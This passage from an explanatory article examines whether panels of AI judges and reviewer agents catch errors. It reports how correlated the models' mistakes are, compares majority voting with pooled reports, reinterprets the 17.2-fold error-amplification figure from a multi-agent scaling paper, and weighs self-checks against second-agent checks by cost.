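Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. The average correlation was 0.389 between companies and about 0.44 within one. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.456.

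Some of the shared errors in the main test may not have been errors, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences. But the test with pairs of answers had fixed correct choices, and its correlation was slightly higher.

In both tests, the panel's majority vote did not beat its best single member by more than chance could explain. A second model clearly helped in Song's experiment, but the two experiments combined opinions differently. In a majority vote, one judge that spots an error is outvoted by five that don't. Song counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, so a second reviewer that missed partly different errors could only add to the total.

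Pooling reports in this way also pools the false alarms. Only about 30 per cent of the findings from Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real, unplanted defects. Pooling therefore suits a team that can easily check each report against a source, because otherwise the team may replace correct figures.

### What a factor of 17.2 measures

Reviewers are also part of a team's structure, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measures how structure affects errors. According to its abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplify them only 4.4 times. Both figures look far too high beside the 10 to 30 per cent increase in errors that the paper reports elsewhere.

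The latest version explains the gap by defining two measures of amplification. Task-level amplification is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and it gives the 10 to 30 per cent figure. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification, which estimates from the text in the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause.

The trace-level factors could not be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or about 1.9. The table compares these factors with ratios calculated from the paper's average success rates.

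| Structure | Who reads whose work | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | No agent reads another's | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents read one another's | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator reads the workers' | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Coordinator, plus some exchange between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

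By this calculation, only the independent teams failed noticeably more often than one agent. The rate of factual errors, a third measure in the paper, was also higher for independent teams than for a single agent, by 4.6 per cent. It was on average 22.7 per cent lower for teams whose agents could check one another's work.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, quotes the large factors alongside the task-level formula but warns against taking them literally. In Banu's own model, a team fails whenever any of its n agents makes an undetected error, so it can fail at most n times as often as one agent, or three times as often for a team of three.

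The high factor for independent teams also doesn't measure how errors spread through shared records, because agents in those teams never read one another's work. A final step joins their outputs without comparing them, so an error can reach the final answer, but no other agent can adopt it on the way. The error gets through because nothing reviews it, not because a belief spreads, although the paper calls this unchecked propagation. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

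The averages combine tasks with very different results. A coordinator raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, but lowered it from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent on a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

The teams may also not have used the same number of tokens as the single agent. The paper states that every system had the same token budget for reasoning. But it also reports that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, although both solved nearly the same share of tasks. Both can be true only if the budget excluded many of the tokens the team used for coordination.

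### When each kind of check is worth its cost

Access to the original source, such as the vehicle register in the bus example, can matter more than who does the checking. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer with the same model and tools as the author can still find new evidence, because it uses the tools to test one doubtful claim instead of to complete the whole task. The reviewer can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they disagree, which an author with a single draft cannot do.

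An agent's own check works better than a second agent's when the evidence that would settle the question is a program it can run or a document it already has open. The agent also remembers where it searched and which figures it rejected. A second agent may not receive those details in a handover, as happened when worker agents left a revenue figure out of their reports to a lead agent. Self-checking works poorly when the agent has misunderstood the task, because its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

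A fresh copy of the same model is more useful when the original conversation is full of arguments for the wrong answer. The copy should receive both the source and the draft, along with a specific question, such as how many electric buses the register lists. A different model makes sense when it is at least as capable as the author, its errors differ from the author's, and the team can check what it reports. Coming from a different company is weak evidence that a model's errors will differ.

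Accounting for computing use can reverse any of these choices. Song's experiment matched the number of reviews but not the computing they used, and it did not record enough data to compare that use. In the debates with a misinformed member, groups of three agents often did better when they answered separately and voted than when they talked for several rounds.

Suppose a second agent catches 40 per cent of errors but costs as much as three self-checks, because it has to read all the documents from the beginning. If each self-check independently catches 20 per cent of the errors that remain, three of them catch

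1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 49%

and the second agent is the worse buy. But an agent that missed an error once will often miss it again. If the second and third self-checks each catch only 5 per cent of what remains, the total is

1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 28%

and the second agent is better. A team can find out which case applies by planting known errors in copies of its own documents and counting how many each kind of check finds for the same money.
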